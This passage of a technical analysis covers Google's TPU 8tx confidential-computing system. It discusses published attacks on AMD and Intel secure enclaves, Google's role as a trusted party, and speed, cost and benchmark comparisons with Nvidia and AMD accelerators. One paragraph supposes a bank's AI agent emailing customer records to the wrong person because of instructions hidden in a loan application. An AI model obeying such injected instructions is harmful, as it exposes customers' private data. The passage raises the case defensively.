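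| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Processor register contents and a disk-encryption key | AMD EPYC | AMD: processor update dated August, platform firmware due in November |

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what this technology should withstand.

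Google promises customers privacy from its own infrastructure, according to Gibson, and this promise supports Schneier's view of what customers expect. A bank could reasonably take the promise to include privacy from the technicians who repair the servers, but AMD's threat model does not fully cover them.

Physical attacks have also become cheap. The TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. After that single visit, an attacker who also controls the host can do the rest in software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The device could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors. At these prices, customers are protected more by restrictions on physical access to the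 data centre than by the cost of the equipment.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw that required physical access.

### What the attacks mean for TPU 8tx

The Mior attack is most relevant to TPU 8tx because researchers at ETH Zurich ran it on a fifth-generation EPYC processor. Their method of reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, describes the attack as software-only, so an attacker would not have to open the server.

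Mior could get a malicious virtual machine past the bank's key server from the earlier example by giving that machine the start-up hash of a harmless one. The key server should therefore refuse any machine whose report shows security firmware without AMD's fix. The bank has less control over the BIOS update, because only Google can install it on a rented machine, and Google has not said how customers could confirm the installation. AMD expects to release the update in December 2026, which gives Google time to install it before TPU 8tx goes on sale.

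Skyfall requires less access than Mior, so an intruder who controlled only the hypervisor could use it on a server without the fixes. The researchers made their test easier by changing the virtual machine's software to pause while the disk key was exposed. They say a real attacker could reach the same point without that change.

Skyfall builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that can leak data through the timing of instructions. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that three of these flaws affect fifth-generation EPYC, which AMD had previously said was not vulnerable to two of them. Google has already applied protections against leaks between virtual machines, and between a virtual machine and the host. Inside a virtual machine, one program may still be able to infer another's data until the customer updates the operating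 system and then stops and restarts the machine.

That could matter if the bank ran its older programs in the same virtual machine as a developer's licensed model. An attacker who took over one of those programs might learn something about the model or the records it was processing. Neither Google nor AMD has reported anyone exploiting the three flaws.

More such findings are likely during the life of the system. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes StackWarp, a flaw that researchers in Germany published in January 2026. It let someone who controlled the host run code inside a protected virtual machine, and it affected AMD processors from the first EPYC generation to the fifth. AMD has released fixes, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

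In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also read and changed protected memory and forged attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that they confirmed the attack on fifth-generation EPYC and that AMD listed firmware updates. Mior later achieved much the same result through a separate flaw, so fixing the first had not made the start-up process safe.

TEE.fail shows that a weak host can undermine the checks on an accelerator. The researchers used attestation keys stolen from the host processor to get around Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads with no protection. Whether TPU 8tx has a similar weakness depends on how Google connects its checks of the host and the TPUs, which it has not published.

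### Google's several roles

In its own data centres, Google has all the access the researchers needed. Its engineers control the hypervisor and the BIOS, and its technicians can reach the servers. Google can divide these powers so that no one person holds them all, but the bank can't verify that division through attestation. Hardware isolation therefore reduces the number of Google employees the bank has to trust, but the bank still has to trust the company.

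The bank relies on Google even more for the TPU, whose certificate Google probably signs. If Google signed firmware that copied data out of the TPU, the bank's key server would accept it as genuine, and AMD's signature on the host's report would not reveal the problem. Google has a strong commercial reason not to do this. A mistake in firmware that only Google has examined, or the theft of a signing key, is more likely. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list government-compelled access as a possible route for a physical attack.

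Google's record of looking for flaws counts in its favour. Its researchers worked on both Skyfall and DDRop, which expose weaknesses in the kind of processors its own cloud relies on.

### What outside checks would add

Google could publish the correct hash for each version of the TPU's firmware. Without these hashes, a customer would know only that Google had signed whatever the TPU was running. Google could also put the hashes in a public log from which nobody could delete entries. If key servers accepted only firmware in that log, Google could not secretly give one customer's TPU a special version. Outside experts would still need to examine the code to judge whether it was safe.

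Audits can find serious flaws before attackers do. AMD (2026) disclosed EPYC vulnerabilities that its own staff and outside auditors had found, including one with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. That flaw could let an attacker with high privileges turn on a debugging interface in the chip. According to TechRadar, Google's experts reviewed AMD's firmware, and an outside reviewer could do the same for the TPU's. An audit covers only the versions that the auditors saw, so Google would need to repeat it after major changes.

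Researchers also need hardware they can modify. The Mior team could not test third- and fourth-generation EPYC because it had no machine whose BIOS it could change. Someone who rents a TPU through Google's cloud has even less control over the equipment. Google could give selected researchers a complete TPU 8tx server and let them publish what they find.

Installing TPU 8tx in the bank's own building would let the bank control physical access to the servers. This would be the strongest defence of the bank's records against TEE.fail and DDRop, although someone could still tamper with the equipment during delivery. The developer's weights, however, would be more exposed. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes the two new systems as better suited to private data centres than to the cloud. Google has not said who would run the hypervisor or install firmware updates at customers' sites.

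The bank would also know where its data was, which attestation usually doesn't prove. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of *attested TLS*, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting a customer's data to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a genuine one. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems.

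Google has not published the protocol for TPU 8tx, so it is unclear whether the finding applies. The bank's check in the earlier example would accept any machine with the right processor, firmware and software, wherever it was. A single compromised machine that still passed the check could therefore expose the records. The bank could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific chips, if Google told it which chips were in which building.

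### Needs that confidentiality does not meet

Attestation can prove which software processed a loan application, but not that the decision was right. A model in a perfectly isolated machine can still misread an applicant's income or treat similar applicants differently, so a bank has to test the model for such errors, as it would on any other hardware.

AI agents create another risk because they can act on the data they read. Suppose the bank lets an agent read applications and send emails. The agent could email one customer's records to another by mistake, or because someone had hidden instructions in an application. Hardware isolation would not stop this, because the bank had given the agent permission to do both. The bank would need to restrict which records the agent could read and whom it could email.

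Isolation doesn't guarantee availability, either. The hypervisor controls when a virtual machine runs, so Google could switch off a machine even if it couldn't read the machine's contents.

Even if Google cannot read the data, a court could order it to hand over the encrypted data, and the bank would remain responsible for its customers' records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued recommendations in 2021 on sending personal data abroad. It could find no effective technical safeguard for cases where a foreign cloud provider needs readable data and its government has excessive powers to demand it. Confidential computing might avoid that situation by keeping readable data from the provider, but the recommendations do not settle whether it would be enough.

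The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, covers TEEs in its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies. It presents them as a way to protect personal data during processing, but warns about side channels and published security flaws. A bank that followed this guidance would have to consider attacks such as Skyfall in its own risk assessment, even if Google managed all the hardware.

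## How fast is TPU 8tx likely to be?

Per chip, TPU 8tx will probably generate answers about a quarter more slowly than TPU 8i but process new input up to a quarter faster. Google has not published TPU 8tx's speed or memory. The estimates in this section assume that it keeps TPU 8t's 12.6 petaflops, 216 GB of HBM and 6,528 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and that nothing else slows the chip down.

### Serving models on a training chip

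The million-token conversation from the earlier examples has a 164 GB cache, and the model has 50 GB of weights. The chip reads both for every new token.

| One million-token conversation (derived) | TPU 8tx | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the cache | 25 ms | 19 ms |
| Reading the cache and the weights | 33 ms | 25 ms |
| Maximum speed, tokens per second | 31 | 40 |
| HBM left over | 2 GB | 74 GB |

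The last row may matter more than the speed. A chip also needs memory for temporary results, and 2 GB is probably too little for them, so an operator would have to split this conversation between two TPU 8tx chips.

The bank's loan applications are a better match for the chip. Each has 10,000 tokens, and the model writes a 500-token assessment.

| One loan application (derived) | TPU 8tx | TPU 8i |
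|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.17 s | 0.21 s |
| Decode, one application at a time | 4.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Applications that fit in memory at once | 101 | 145 |
| Chip time per application, with memory full | 0.33 s | 0.33 s |

For a single application, TPU 8i is clearly faster unless the answer is very short. TPU 8tx finishes prefill 0.04 seconds sooner but takes about 2 milliseconds longer to write each token, so it finishes first only if the answer is shorter than about 22 tokens. That length would be enough for "approve" or "refer to a human", but not for an assessment.

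When their memory is full, the two chips process applications at the same rate. Each decode step takes about 33 milliseconds on either chip and produces one token for every application in the batch. TPU 8tx has fewer applications in its batch, but its faster prefill makes up the difference. A bank that processes its applications overnight might therefore lose nothing by using TPU 8tx.

This result depends on four-bit arithmetic. Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the throughput of TPU 8t's matrix units, which suggests a peak of about 6.3 petaflops in FP8. If TPU 8i reaches 10.1 petaflops in FP8, as one of Google's slides indicates, it would also be the faster chip for eight-bit prefill. The bank's application would then take about 0.50 seconds of chip time on TPU 8tx, while on TPU 8i it would still take 0.33 seconds.

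TPU 8tx is less suited to AI agents, although Google Cloud recommends it for "autonomous agents". Most of an agent's input is already in the cache at each step, so there is little prefill to do. The chip spends most of its time reading memory, which TPU 8i does 32% faster.

### From the torus to Boardfly

TPU 8tx replaces TPU 8t's 3D torus with Boardfly. TechRadar reports Google's claim that this gives TPU 8tx up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t. EconoTimes notes that Google did not state the test conditions.

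The benefit depends on how many chips a customer uses. The table compares the longest route in each network. Google gives the figures for 1,024 chips. The others follow from the two layouts, assuming the rows of each torus close into rings.

| Chips | Torus | Longest route, torus | Longest route, Boardfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2×2×1 | 2 hops | 1 hop |
| 8 | 2×2×2 | 3 hops | 3 hops |
| 32 | 2×4×4 | 5 hops | 3 hops |
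| 64 | 4×4×4 | 6 hops | Up to 7 hops |
| 1,024 | 8×8×16 | 16 hops | 7 hops |

A model running on eight chips would gain nothing from the shorter maximum route. Even in a large pod, the average route shrinks from eight hops to roughly five and a half, a smaller reduction than for the longest route.

Whole answers are also unlikely to arrive twice as fast. The longest network route falls from 16 hops to seven. If network delay falls in the same proportion, the time to produce a token would halve only if the chips had spent 89% of it waiting for the network. Reading memory takes as long as before, so Google's figure probably describes communication alone, or a workload that consists almost entirely of it. Google limited its similar claim for TPU 8i to communication-heavy workloads.

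TPU 8tx would also lack TPU 8i's Collectives Acceleration Engine, because its chip has SparseCores instead. Boardfly would deliver messages sooner, but the chip would take longer to process them.

It is not obvious how the TPU 8t chip connects to a Boardfly network. A torus uses six links per chip, but a fully connected Boardfly board needs seven per chip, three to the other chips on the board and four leading off it. Google may have given the chip spare connections or split an existing one. If Google wired each board as a ring instead, six links would be enough, but the longest route could grow to 11 hops.

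### How large is a pod?

Google has not published the size of a TPU 8tx pod. If it matches TPU 8i's, it has 1,152 chips, and these totals follow:

1,152 × 12.6 petaflops ≈ 14.5 exaflops

1,152 × 216 GB ≈ 249 TB of HBM

If only 1,024 of the chips are active at once, as in a TPU 8i pod, the totals fall to 12.9 exaflops and 221 TB.

Even with all 1,152 chips working, the pod would have only 12% of the computing power and memory of a TPU 8t pod, which explains why Google describes its training as small-scale. The pod would still be large for inference, with 4.5 times as many chips as Google's previous inference pod, according to xpu.pub. Its memory could hold about 5,000 copies of the example model's weights, or about 1,160 conversations of a million tokens each if every conversation also needed its own copy of the weights.

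### Fine-tuning and small-scale training

The choice of chip should benefit training, because arithmetic limits training speed. According to TechRadar, Google expects customers to fine-tune and distil models and train agents on private data without moving the data between clusters. For example, a bank could adapt a model and then serve it on the same protected system.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes the example model on 10,000 past applications, or 100 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to run the model and four to work out the corrections. With 100 billion weights, the total is:

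6 × 100 billion × 100 million = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

Training this model would take at least eight TPU 8tx chips because of the memory required. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the corrections and their running averages, for a total of 1.6 TB. Eight chips have 1.73 TB. If they ran in FP8 at 40% of their estimated peak, they would finish the job in about 50 minutes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses far less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

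"Small-scale" training can still produce a substantial model. Training the same model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the same assumptions, a pod of 1,152 chips would need about five days, compared with 14 hours for a full TPU 8t pod. The largest models need far more computation, and the torus has a clear advantage for training them.

The torus also suits the traffic of large training runs, as ServeTheHome notes. Neighbouring cubes of 64 chips in a torus share 16 links, but two Boardfly groups share only one. Training software could work around this by adding up the corrections inside each group first, so that each group sends one total instead of 32. A job that fits in a single group of 32 chips would avoid the problem.

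When a run spans several pods, TPU 8t can speed up traffic between them by sending data from its HBM to a network card without going through the host. Google has not said whether TPU 8tx keeps this feature, or how it would protect data that never passes through the EPYC processor.

### What does confidentiality cost?

Google claims a near-zero performance penalty for TPU 8tx, according to TechRadar, but has published no measurements. The closest comparison is the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that this mode cut the H100's throughput by 4% to 8% when it ran language models, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) had earlier benchmarked the same generation of GPUs and found a loss below 7% for most typical queries and near zero for larger models and longer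 inputs. They traced most of the loss to transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

Encryption slows transfers between the H100 and its host because one side must encrypt the data and the other must decrypt it. Once the data is inside the H100, the GPU multiplies matrices at its usual speed, and it doesn't encrypt its HBM.

During decode, the host and the accelerator exchange small messages at every step, such as the new tokens and instructions for the next batch. Suppose encryption adds 0.2 milliseconds to each step on TPU 8tx:

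| Work in one decode step | Time without encryption | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion FP4 weights, one short request | 0.6 ms | 33% |
| Model with 100 billion FP4 weights, one loan application | 7.9 ms | 2.5% |
| Same model, memory full | 33 ms | 0.6% |

The 0.2 milliseconds is only an illustration, but any fixed delay would produce the same pattern. The slowdown is greatest for a small model serving one user. A large model serving a full batch barely slows down, because the chip does much more work for the same delay. Long prefills are barely affected for the same reason.

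Encryption adds more delay to large transfers. Nvidia measured about 4 GB/s between the host and an H100 in confidential mode when the CPU did the encryption in software. At that speed, loading the example model's 50 GB of weights would take 12.5 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds at the full speed of TPU 8t's host link. The weights load only once, when the model starts, but KV caches could move in and out of host memory all day. Fifth-generation EPYC supports up to 8 TB of memory per socket, according to AMD, enough for 48 of the million-token caches. Fetching one would take 2.6 seconds at full speed and 41 seconds at 4 GB/s.

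TPU 8tx may avoid most of this slowdown if Google uses Trusted I/O, which lets devices access the EPYC processor's protected memory directly. Transfers could then run close to full speed, and most work would plausibly see almost no slowdown. The slowdown could be larger if Google also encrypts the TPU's HBM or the links between TPUs, since decode depends heavily on both.

The host's own work slows down too. On Google's confidential virtual machines with third-generation EPYC processors, AMD (2024) measured a performance loss of about 8% for the database MySQL and 7% for the web server NGINX. The video converter FFmpeg, which spends most of its time computing, ran at about the same speed. AMD sells the processors and ran these tests itself. The tests used no accelerators, so they are weak evidence about a language model's speed and more relevant to the bank's older programs, which might run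 on the same host.

### What a fair test would measure

To measure how much confidentiality protection slows TPU 8tx, a tester should run the same system twice, once with protection on and once with it off, using the same model, number format and software. Comparing TPU 8tx with TPU 8t wouldn't isolate this effect because the two systems have different networks and hosts, and a faster network could mask any slowdown from encryption. If Google doesn't let customers turn protection off, it would have to run the unprotected test itself or give an outside tester special access.

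A second test should compare TPU 8tx with the same number of TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips. Running the test on eight chips and again on several hundred would show at what scale Boardfly starts to help. The research firm SemiAnalysis's September benchmark of Ironwood is a model for this kind of test, and it compares chips in the same number format. The firm calls one of its comparisons "apples to bananas" because one system ran prefill and decode on separate chips and the other did not.

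For both tests, the tester should report the time to the first token, the time between tokens and the total output per chip, along with the input length, output length and batch size. The results should include the slowest 1% of requests, because averages would hide occasional long waits. The workloads should range from a small model with one user, where encryption probably adds the most overhead, to agents whose caches move in and out of host memory. The tester should also record how long the system takes to start, including attestation and loading the weights.

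AMD's security fixes for attacks such as Mior and Skyfall may slow some operations, so a benchmark should list its firmware versions and use the ones that a bank's key server would accept.

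## How do the new systems compare with Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators?

Per package, TPU 8i Max has a lower peak speed and less memory bandwidth than the newest accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, but probably more memory. It could still produce tokens more cheaply, depending on what Google charges. Ironwood, the previous TPU generation, was usually slower than Nvidia's chips in an outside test but cost less per token. TPU 8tx has an established competitor in confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered on its accelerators for years.

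### Speed and memory per package

Nvidia's current accelerator is Rubin, which Tom's Hardware calls R200, and AMD's is the MI455X. Rubin's figures in the table come from Nvidia, and the MI455X's come from AMD. The TPU 8i Max figures are double those of TPU 8i.

| Per package | TPU 8i Max | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (petaflops) | About 20.2 (derived) | 35, or 50 with sparsity | 40 |
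| HBM bandwidth | About 17.2 TB/s (derived) | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 576 GB if each chip keeps all its memory (derived) | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Links to other accelerators | Not disclosed | 3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |

Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops for Rubin assumes *sparsity*, meaning that enough of the numbers are zero for the chip to skip part of the arithmetic. Tom's Hardware uses this figure, which puts TPU 8i Max at about 40% of Rubin's speed. Without sparsity, Rubin reaches 35 petaflops, and TPU 8i Max reaches 58% of that. AMD also uses the lower figure when it compares Rubin with its own MI455X. TPU 8i Max has about half the MI455X's speed.

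The ranking could change in the eight-bit format FP8, for which Nvidia lists 17.5 petaflops and AMD lists 20 for the MI455X. If TPU 8i runs FP8 as fast as FP4, as one of Google's slides suggests, TPU 8i Max would reach 20.2 petaflops in FP8, roughly matching the MI455X.

TPU 8i Max has about 90% of Rubin's memory bandwidth under Nvidia's revised specifications. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported the revision in October. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (in English, "Nvidia has reduced Vera Rubin's official bandwidth figures"), memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, while computing speed stayed the same. Tom's Hardware uses the earlier 22 TB/s, which was already out of date and would put TPU 8i Max at 78%. Nvidia made a larger cut to HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller system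 with eight GPUs. Its new total is 130 TB/s, or about 16.3 TB/s per GPU, slightly less than TPU 8i Max.

Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators use HBM4, which has twice as many data connections per stack as the previous generation. TPU 8i uses the older HBM3e, according to heise online. AMD's accelerator gets 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth from 12 stacks, while TPU 8i Max would need 16 stacks to reach 17.2 TB/s. The extra stacks may also let it hold more data than either rival.

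### From peak speed to cost per token

The cost per token is the hardware's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The hourly cost includes electricity, cooling, space and the purchase price spread over the hardware's life. Token output depends on memory and software as well as peak speed.

The table applies the three sets of specifications to the example model from earlier sections, which has 50 GB of weights and a 164 GB cache for each million-token conversation. All the figures are derived, exclude sparsity, and assume each chip runs at full speed.

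| Example model on one package | TPU 8i Max | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a new million-token prompt | 75 s | 43 s | 38 s |
| Maximum speed of one conversation, tokens per second | 80 | 90 | 109 |
| Conversations that fit in memory | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total output with memory full, tokens per second | 95 | 90 | 123 |

Rubin and the MI455X are far ahead in prefill, which depends on arithmetic. The gap is smaller in decode, which depends on memory bandwidth. When each package holds as many conversations as it can, TPU 8i Max slightly outperforms Rubin because three conversations share each read of the weights. If Google fits only 384 GB of memory, TPU 8i Max would hold two conversations and produce 91 tokens per second. Decode matters more for AI agents because most of their input is already cached.

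With memory full, TPU 8i Max would produce cheaper tokens than the MI455X if an hour on it cost less than 77% of the price of an hour on the MI455X. Google has not published a price for TPU 8i Max or its power use, which affects the hourly cost. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the data centre's other power use.

Chips also differ in how close they get to their peak speed. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Ironwood's matrix units work on blocks 256 numbers wide and fill any unused space with zeros. In Llama 3 8B, attention heads have a dimension of 128, so the matrix units can reach at most half their peak speed during attention. With a dimension of 64, as in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the limit is a quarter. GPUs work on smaller blocks, so they lose much less speed. The example model also has a head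 dimension of 128, so if TPU 8i's matrix units are as wide as Ironwood's, the prefill in the table would take about 140 seconds instead of 75.

Larger models depend on the network as well. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM, and AMD's equivalent, Helios, joins 72 GPUs with 31 TB. A TPU 8i pod has 1,152 chips and about 332 TB, though Google has not said how large a TPU 8i Max pod will be. In TechTarget, the analyst Ron Westfall notes that data moving between Nvidia racks must cross an ordinary data-centre network, which adds delay. That delay affects only work that needs more than one rack. A model with 2 trillion FP4 weights takes up 1 TB, so a single Rubin rack could hold it along with more than a hundred of the example's million-token caches.

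For very long contexts, Nvidia recommends pairing Vera Rubin with racks of another processor, Groq 3 LPX. Nvidia projects that this combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with trillions of weights. Its hardest cases have 400,000 tokens in the cache. TPU 8i Max may therefore have to compete with this combination as well as with Rubin alone.

### What the InferenceX test found

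The best outside evidence on TPU costs comes from SemiAnalysis, which used its InferenceX benchmark in September 2026 to compare Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300. Those GPUs belong to the Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin.

All three chips ran Qwen3.5-397B in FP8. The model has 397 billion weights but uses 17 billion of them for each token, according to Google. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Prefill and decode ran on the same chips, an arrangement called *aggregated serving*. None of the runs used speculative decoding.

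| Result | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second for each user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | 9.8 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.2 cents |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |
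| Hourly cost per chip (derived) | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |

At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood cost 19% less per token than the B200 and 34% less than the B300. SemiAnalysis's claim of "up to 50% better performance per dollar" comes from a slower setting, 20 tokens per second with 256 requests at once. Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300 at that setting, but users waited longer for an answer to begin. At a median response time of about 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper than Ironwood.

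At the setting used for the 50% claim, SemiAnalysis measured Ironwood as only 5% faster than the B200. Most of Ironwood's advantage came from its hourly cost, which SemiAnalysis estimated to be about 30% lower. A company that could get B200s for a third less than SemiAnalysis assumed would gain no advantage from Ironwood.

The result also depends on whose costs the calculation uses. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* (total cost of ownership) distinguishes what a chip costs its designer from what a customer pays, which includes the designer's profit. The firm estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour. On that basis, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 rises from 50% to 77%, and its advantage over the B300 from 96% to 130%. The lower figures apply to a large AI company that buys its own TPUs. A customer renting from Google Cloud would need to repeat the calculation with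 the rental price.

The choice of FP8 helped Ironwood, which has no FP4 circuits. Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia's GPUs are still ahead if they run the model in FP4, but that FP4 reduces the quality of the answers. The FP8 comparison matters less to a customer who can accept that loss.

Google also chose the model and helped tune the software for it. Ibarra and colleagues say that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks to prepare, while other models need new low-level code just to match GPUs. If Google starts with models that suit its chips, which would be reasonable, the first results may look better than later ones. The test did not cover AI agents.

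#### The comparison with GB300 NVL72

SemiAnalysis also compared Ironwood with GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The GB300 system used *disaggregated serving*, which runs prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. In aggregated serving, where the same chips do both, a long new prompt can delay answers they are already generating. Separate groups avoid this delay, and the operator can adjust the size and settings of each.

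The GB300 system delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, and the two were close at short and long ones. The comparison was unequal because Ironwood still used aggregated serving. Google has used disaggregated serving for Gemini for years, but its software for outside customers did not yet have an optimised version of it.

That difference favoured Nvidia, but SemiAnalysis also used Google's own hourly cost for Ironwood in this comparison, which favoured Google. Using the customer's hourly cost would widen the gap from 30% to about 53%.

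The gap matters because leading AI companies use disaggregated serving in production, according to SemiAnalysis. Ibarra and colleagues expect Ironwood to catch up when Google finishes its version, but the September test does not show that it will.

### What carries over to the eighth generation

The test shows that a TPU can be slower than a GPU and still produce cheaper tokens. TPU 8i Max could also produce cheaper tokens than Rubin, even if it is slower, as long as Google keeps the chip's hourly cost low enough. Some of the software work should carry over to the new chip, though engineers will have to adapt it to the Boardfly network and the Collectives Acceleration Engine.

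The percentages do not apply to the new systems, because both sides now have new hardware. TPU 8i can run FP4, so it no longer has Ironwood's main disadvantage in number formats. Ibarra and colleagues expected it to be competitive with Vera Rubin NVL72 but had not tested TPU 8i or TPU 8i Max.

Rubin may also be a much harder competitor than Blackwell. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Driving Performance Per Watt* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave measured ten times as much throughput per megawatt on Rubin as on Grace Blackwell NVL72 when running the model DeepSeek-R1. On its product page, Nvidia also claims that Rubin has one-tenth the cost per token of GB200 NVL72 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, another open-weight model. Google claims up to 80% better performance per dollar for TPU 8i than for Ironwood.

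The companies used different baselines, so these claims do not show that Nvidia has improved more than five times as much as Google. A large gain can come from choosing a setting where the older system performed badly. The fairest comparison would run the same model on TPU 8i Max and Rubin, with disaggregated serving on both.

### Confidential computing on rival accelerators

Nvidia announced confidential computing for the H100 in 2022, and by 2024 Microsoft was renting out protected H100 machines. The GPU proves its identity through attestation, encrypts data on the link to the host and blocks outside access to its memory. A customer can use eight H100s in one protected virtual machine, but the GPUs do not encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's network between GPUs.

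Nvidia added encryption to NVLink with the next generation, Blackwell. In January 2026, it presented Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the CPUs, all 72 GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. The rack's host CPU, Vera, is an Arm design, which supports the view that Google needed EPYC because of a limitation in Axion, not in Arm processors generally.

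AMD offers similar protection on the MI455X. According to *AMD CDNA 5 Architecture*, the GPU supports a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O, which TPU 8tx probably uses to connect its TPUs to the host. The MI455X can also encrypt its links to other GPUs, and a protected virtual machine can run across several GPUs.

| System | Link to the host | Links between accelerators | Most accelerators protected together |
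|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Encrypted | Not encrypted | 8 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected | Protected | 72 |
| AMD MI455X | Trusted I/O | Optional encryption | Up to 72 in one network |
| TPU 8tx | Encrypted, according to AMD | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The missing information about TPU 8tx matters most for models too large for one chip. If TPU 8tx has the same memory as TPU 8t, a model with 2 trillion FP4 weights would need at least five chips to hold the weights alone. Nvidia says Vera Rubin NVL72 protects the traffic between its chips.

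Nvidia's longer history also gives customers more evidence, including the measurements of the H100's slowdown and the TEE.fail attack. No comparable studies of TPU 8tx exist yet.

### Why CUDA gives Nvidia an advantage

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is the software platform developers use to program its GPUs. It now includes many libraries of *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention. Engineers tune each kernel to a chip's memory and arithmetic units, so a company that moves to another chip may have to replace these kernels and test everything again.

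Tuning can matter as much as the choice of chip. Ibarra and colleagues describe an Ironwood kernel that used so much on-chip memory for its current calculation that it had little room to load the next data in advance. After Google's engineers reduced the size of each calculation, a small Qwen model decoded 49% faster on the same hardware. A separate change to the KV cache layout removed padding and doubled the usable cache space in one configuration. It raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests and cut the median wait for the first token by 95%, because requests no longer had to wait for space.

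Most developers don't write kernels. They use PyTorch, a framework that calls the right kernels for them. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) cites estimates that developers create more than 85% of AI applications with PyTorch. Meta designed it to work with Nvidia's GPUs, and most later work on it has also focused on them.

New models also tend to run well on Nvidia first. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, concentrate on Nvidia when a model comes out. Ibarra and colleagues call the programs' launch-day support for AMD "passable". AMD says that ROCm, its alternative to CUDA, supports PyTorch and vLLM from the day of release.

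### What TorchTPU changes

PyTorch users could already run models on TPUs, but their code had to pass through extra layers of software. For example, vLLM used TorchAX to translate PyTorch operations into JAX, Google's framework. Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, said in The Stack that using TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

TorchTPU lets PyTorch treat a TPU as one of its own devices. Google introduced it in an April 2026 post, *TorchTPU*, by Basile, Ko and colleagues, and open-sourced the code in October. In the simplest case, a developer moves a model to a TPU by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code, according to a Google slide deck also called *TorchTPU* (2026).

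Developers can run the model one operation at a time to find errors, then compile it for speed. TorchTPU uses Google's existing compiler and can call kernels that engineers wrote for JAX, so Google can build on much of its earlier work. TorchTPU also lets vLLM and SGLang reuse more of their ordinary PyTorch code, which should make it quicker to support new models.

The one-word change works best for code that contains only standard PyTorch operations. A company that has written its own CUDA kernels still needs TPU versions of them. Even standard code may run slowly if the model's dimensions don't suit the matrix units. TorchTPU therefore helps much more with getting a model to run on a TPU than with lowering its running costs.

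In September, Ibarra and colleagues listed several features that Google still had to finish or optimise for outside customers:

- speculative decoding;
- disaggregated serving;
- moving KV caches between HBM and other memory;
- support for more models, including Kimi K3 and GLM5.3.

The missing cache features matter most for TPU 8i Max, because Google is selling it for agents with long contexts. SemiAnalysis was preparing to test TPUs on AgentX, its benchmark of agent sessions, which would be a better guide to this kind of work than the September results.

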